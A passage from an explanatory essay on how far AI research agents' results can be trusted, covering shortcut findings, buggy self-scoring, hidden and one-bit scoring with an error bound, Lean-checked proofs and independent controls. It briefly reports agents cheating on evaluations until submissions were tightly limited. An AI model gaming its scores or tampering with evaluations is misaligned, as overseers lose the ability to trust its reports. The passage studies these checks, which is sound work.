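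Testing on harder problems of the same kind did not expose the shortcuts, because the patterns held there too. The team learned more by applying the two leading methods, which the agents had developed on chat data, to other subjects. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the programming results worse. On a much larger model, one of the agents' methods improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents had evidently found something useful, but the 0.97 overstates how well it works elsewhere.

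Agents' own faulty code can also produce misleading results. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which bugs in the evaluation code produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data. Later attempts could not beat a perfect score, so the search stopped making progress.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues took scoring away from the agents. A separate program scored each attempt on data whose answers the agents never saw and used another hidden set to choose the final model. The researchers tested this on 30 data science competitions, measuring where the agents would have ranked among the human entrants. Agents that scored themselves reached an average percentile of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. With hidden scoring, the averages were 71.8 and 76.0. Choosing the final model on fresh data made little difference, so the researchers attribute the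 earlier stagnation to unreliable scoring rather than memorised answers.

A stricter option is to reveal only whether each new model beats the previous best. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents did as well or better with this one-bit feedback as with full scores. It also makes it possible to calculate how far selection could have inflated the result. If N different sequences of feedback were possible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error rate is within

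ε = √[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)]

of the true one, where n is the number of test cases. With 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 test cases, N is about 14 million. For 95% confidence across all seven improvements, δ is 0.05/7 and ε is 4.7 percentage points. The guarantee covers only data from the same source, so a shortcut present in the hidden test would still go unnoticed. Simply limiting the number of submissions is less effective. Wen and colleagues found that it stopped the cheating only at very low limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

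### Proofs and proxies

In some fields, a checker can verify the whole claim. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

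Trying many times does no harm when the checker is this strict. Suppose that a check wrongly passes a false result with probability α. The chance that at least one of m independent false results will pass is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

The Lean proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, so an agent can discard a million failed proofs and keep the one that passes. People only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Repeated attempts are riskier with a statistical test that has a 5% false positive rate. If an agent tests only false hypotheses, the chance that at least one passes is 64% after 20 independent attempts and 99.4% after 100.

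In most empirical research, the score is only a proxy for the claim. A laboratory can measure the yield of a predicted reaction, but it is much harder to measure whether a model will behave safely in situations that nobody has tried. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research involves many tasks whose results are hard to judge. Agents' work could therefore look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive. The false microbe counts in the cancer data show that this can happen in human research too.

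### Cheap controls and independent measurement

Agents also make it much cheaper to test a claim thoroughly. The virtual-cell campaign cost about $1.70 per experiment ($7,703/4,550). At that rate, 100 runs with shuffled answers would cost about $170. Working unattended, an agent could also hold out each laboratory's data in turn, or retrain a model repeatedly, leaving out one input at a time.

Some evidence suggests that agents do such work well. Wen and colleagues report that their agents usually ran extensive ablations, which removed most of the components that did not help. When not given a fixed workflow, the agents also designed quick, low-compute experiments to test ideas before full training. In the virtual-cell campaign, the supervising agent investigated why two scores disagreed and traced the disagreement to measurement depth.

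In a second study, Claude agents looked for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests are better evidence than the original scores because the agents had not used them to choose their methods.

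The comparison with people is less informative. Claude's best method for reducing deception performed 20% better than the best proposal from 28 human safety researchers. But the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, while Claude made more than 150 attempts.

Most of the agents' ablations tested whether a component raised the score, not whether the score measured the right thing. In the case of the two hospitals, an agent that removed whatever did not improve accuracy would keep the mark on the X-rays and might discard the parts showing the lungs. People who commission such research therefore need to require controls that could prove the claim wrong, such as a comparison with a model that lacks the information the original is claimed to use. There is still little evidence on how often agents choose such controls without being told to.

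Anthropic calls for evaluations that agents cannot tamper with and for people to inspect both the results and the methods. If the claim is about the physical world, the final evidence should also come from measurements the agent did not make or interpret. A-Lab's own software identified its products, whereas Arc held the measurements for the blind cell lines in the Virtual Cell Challenge.
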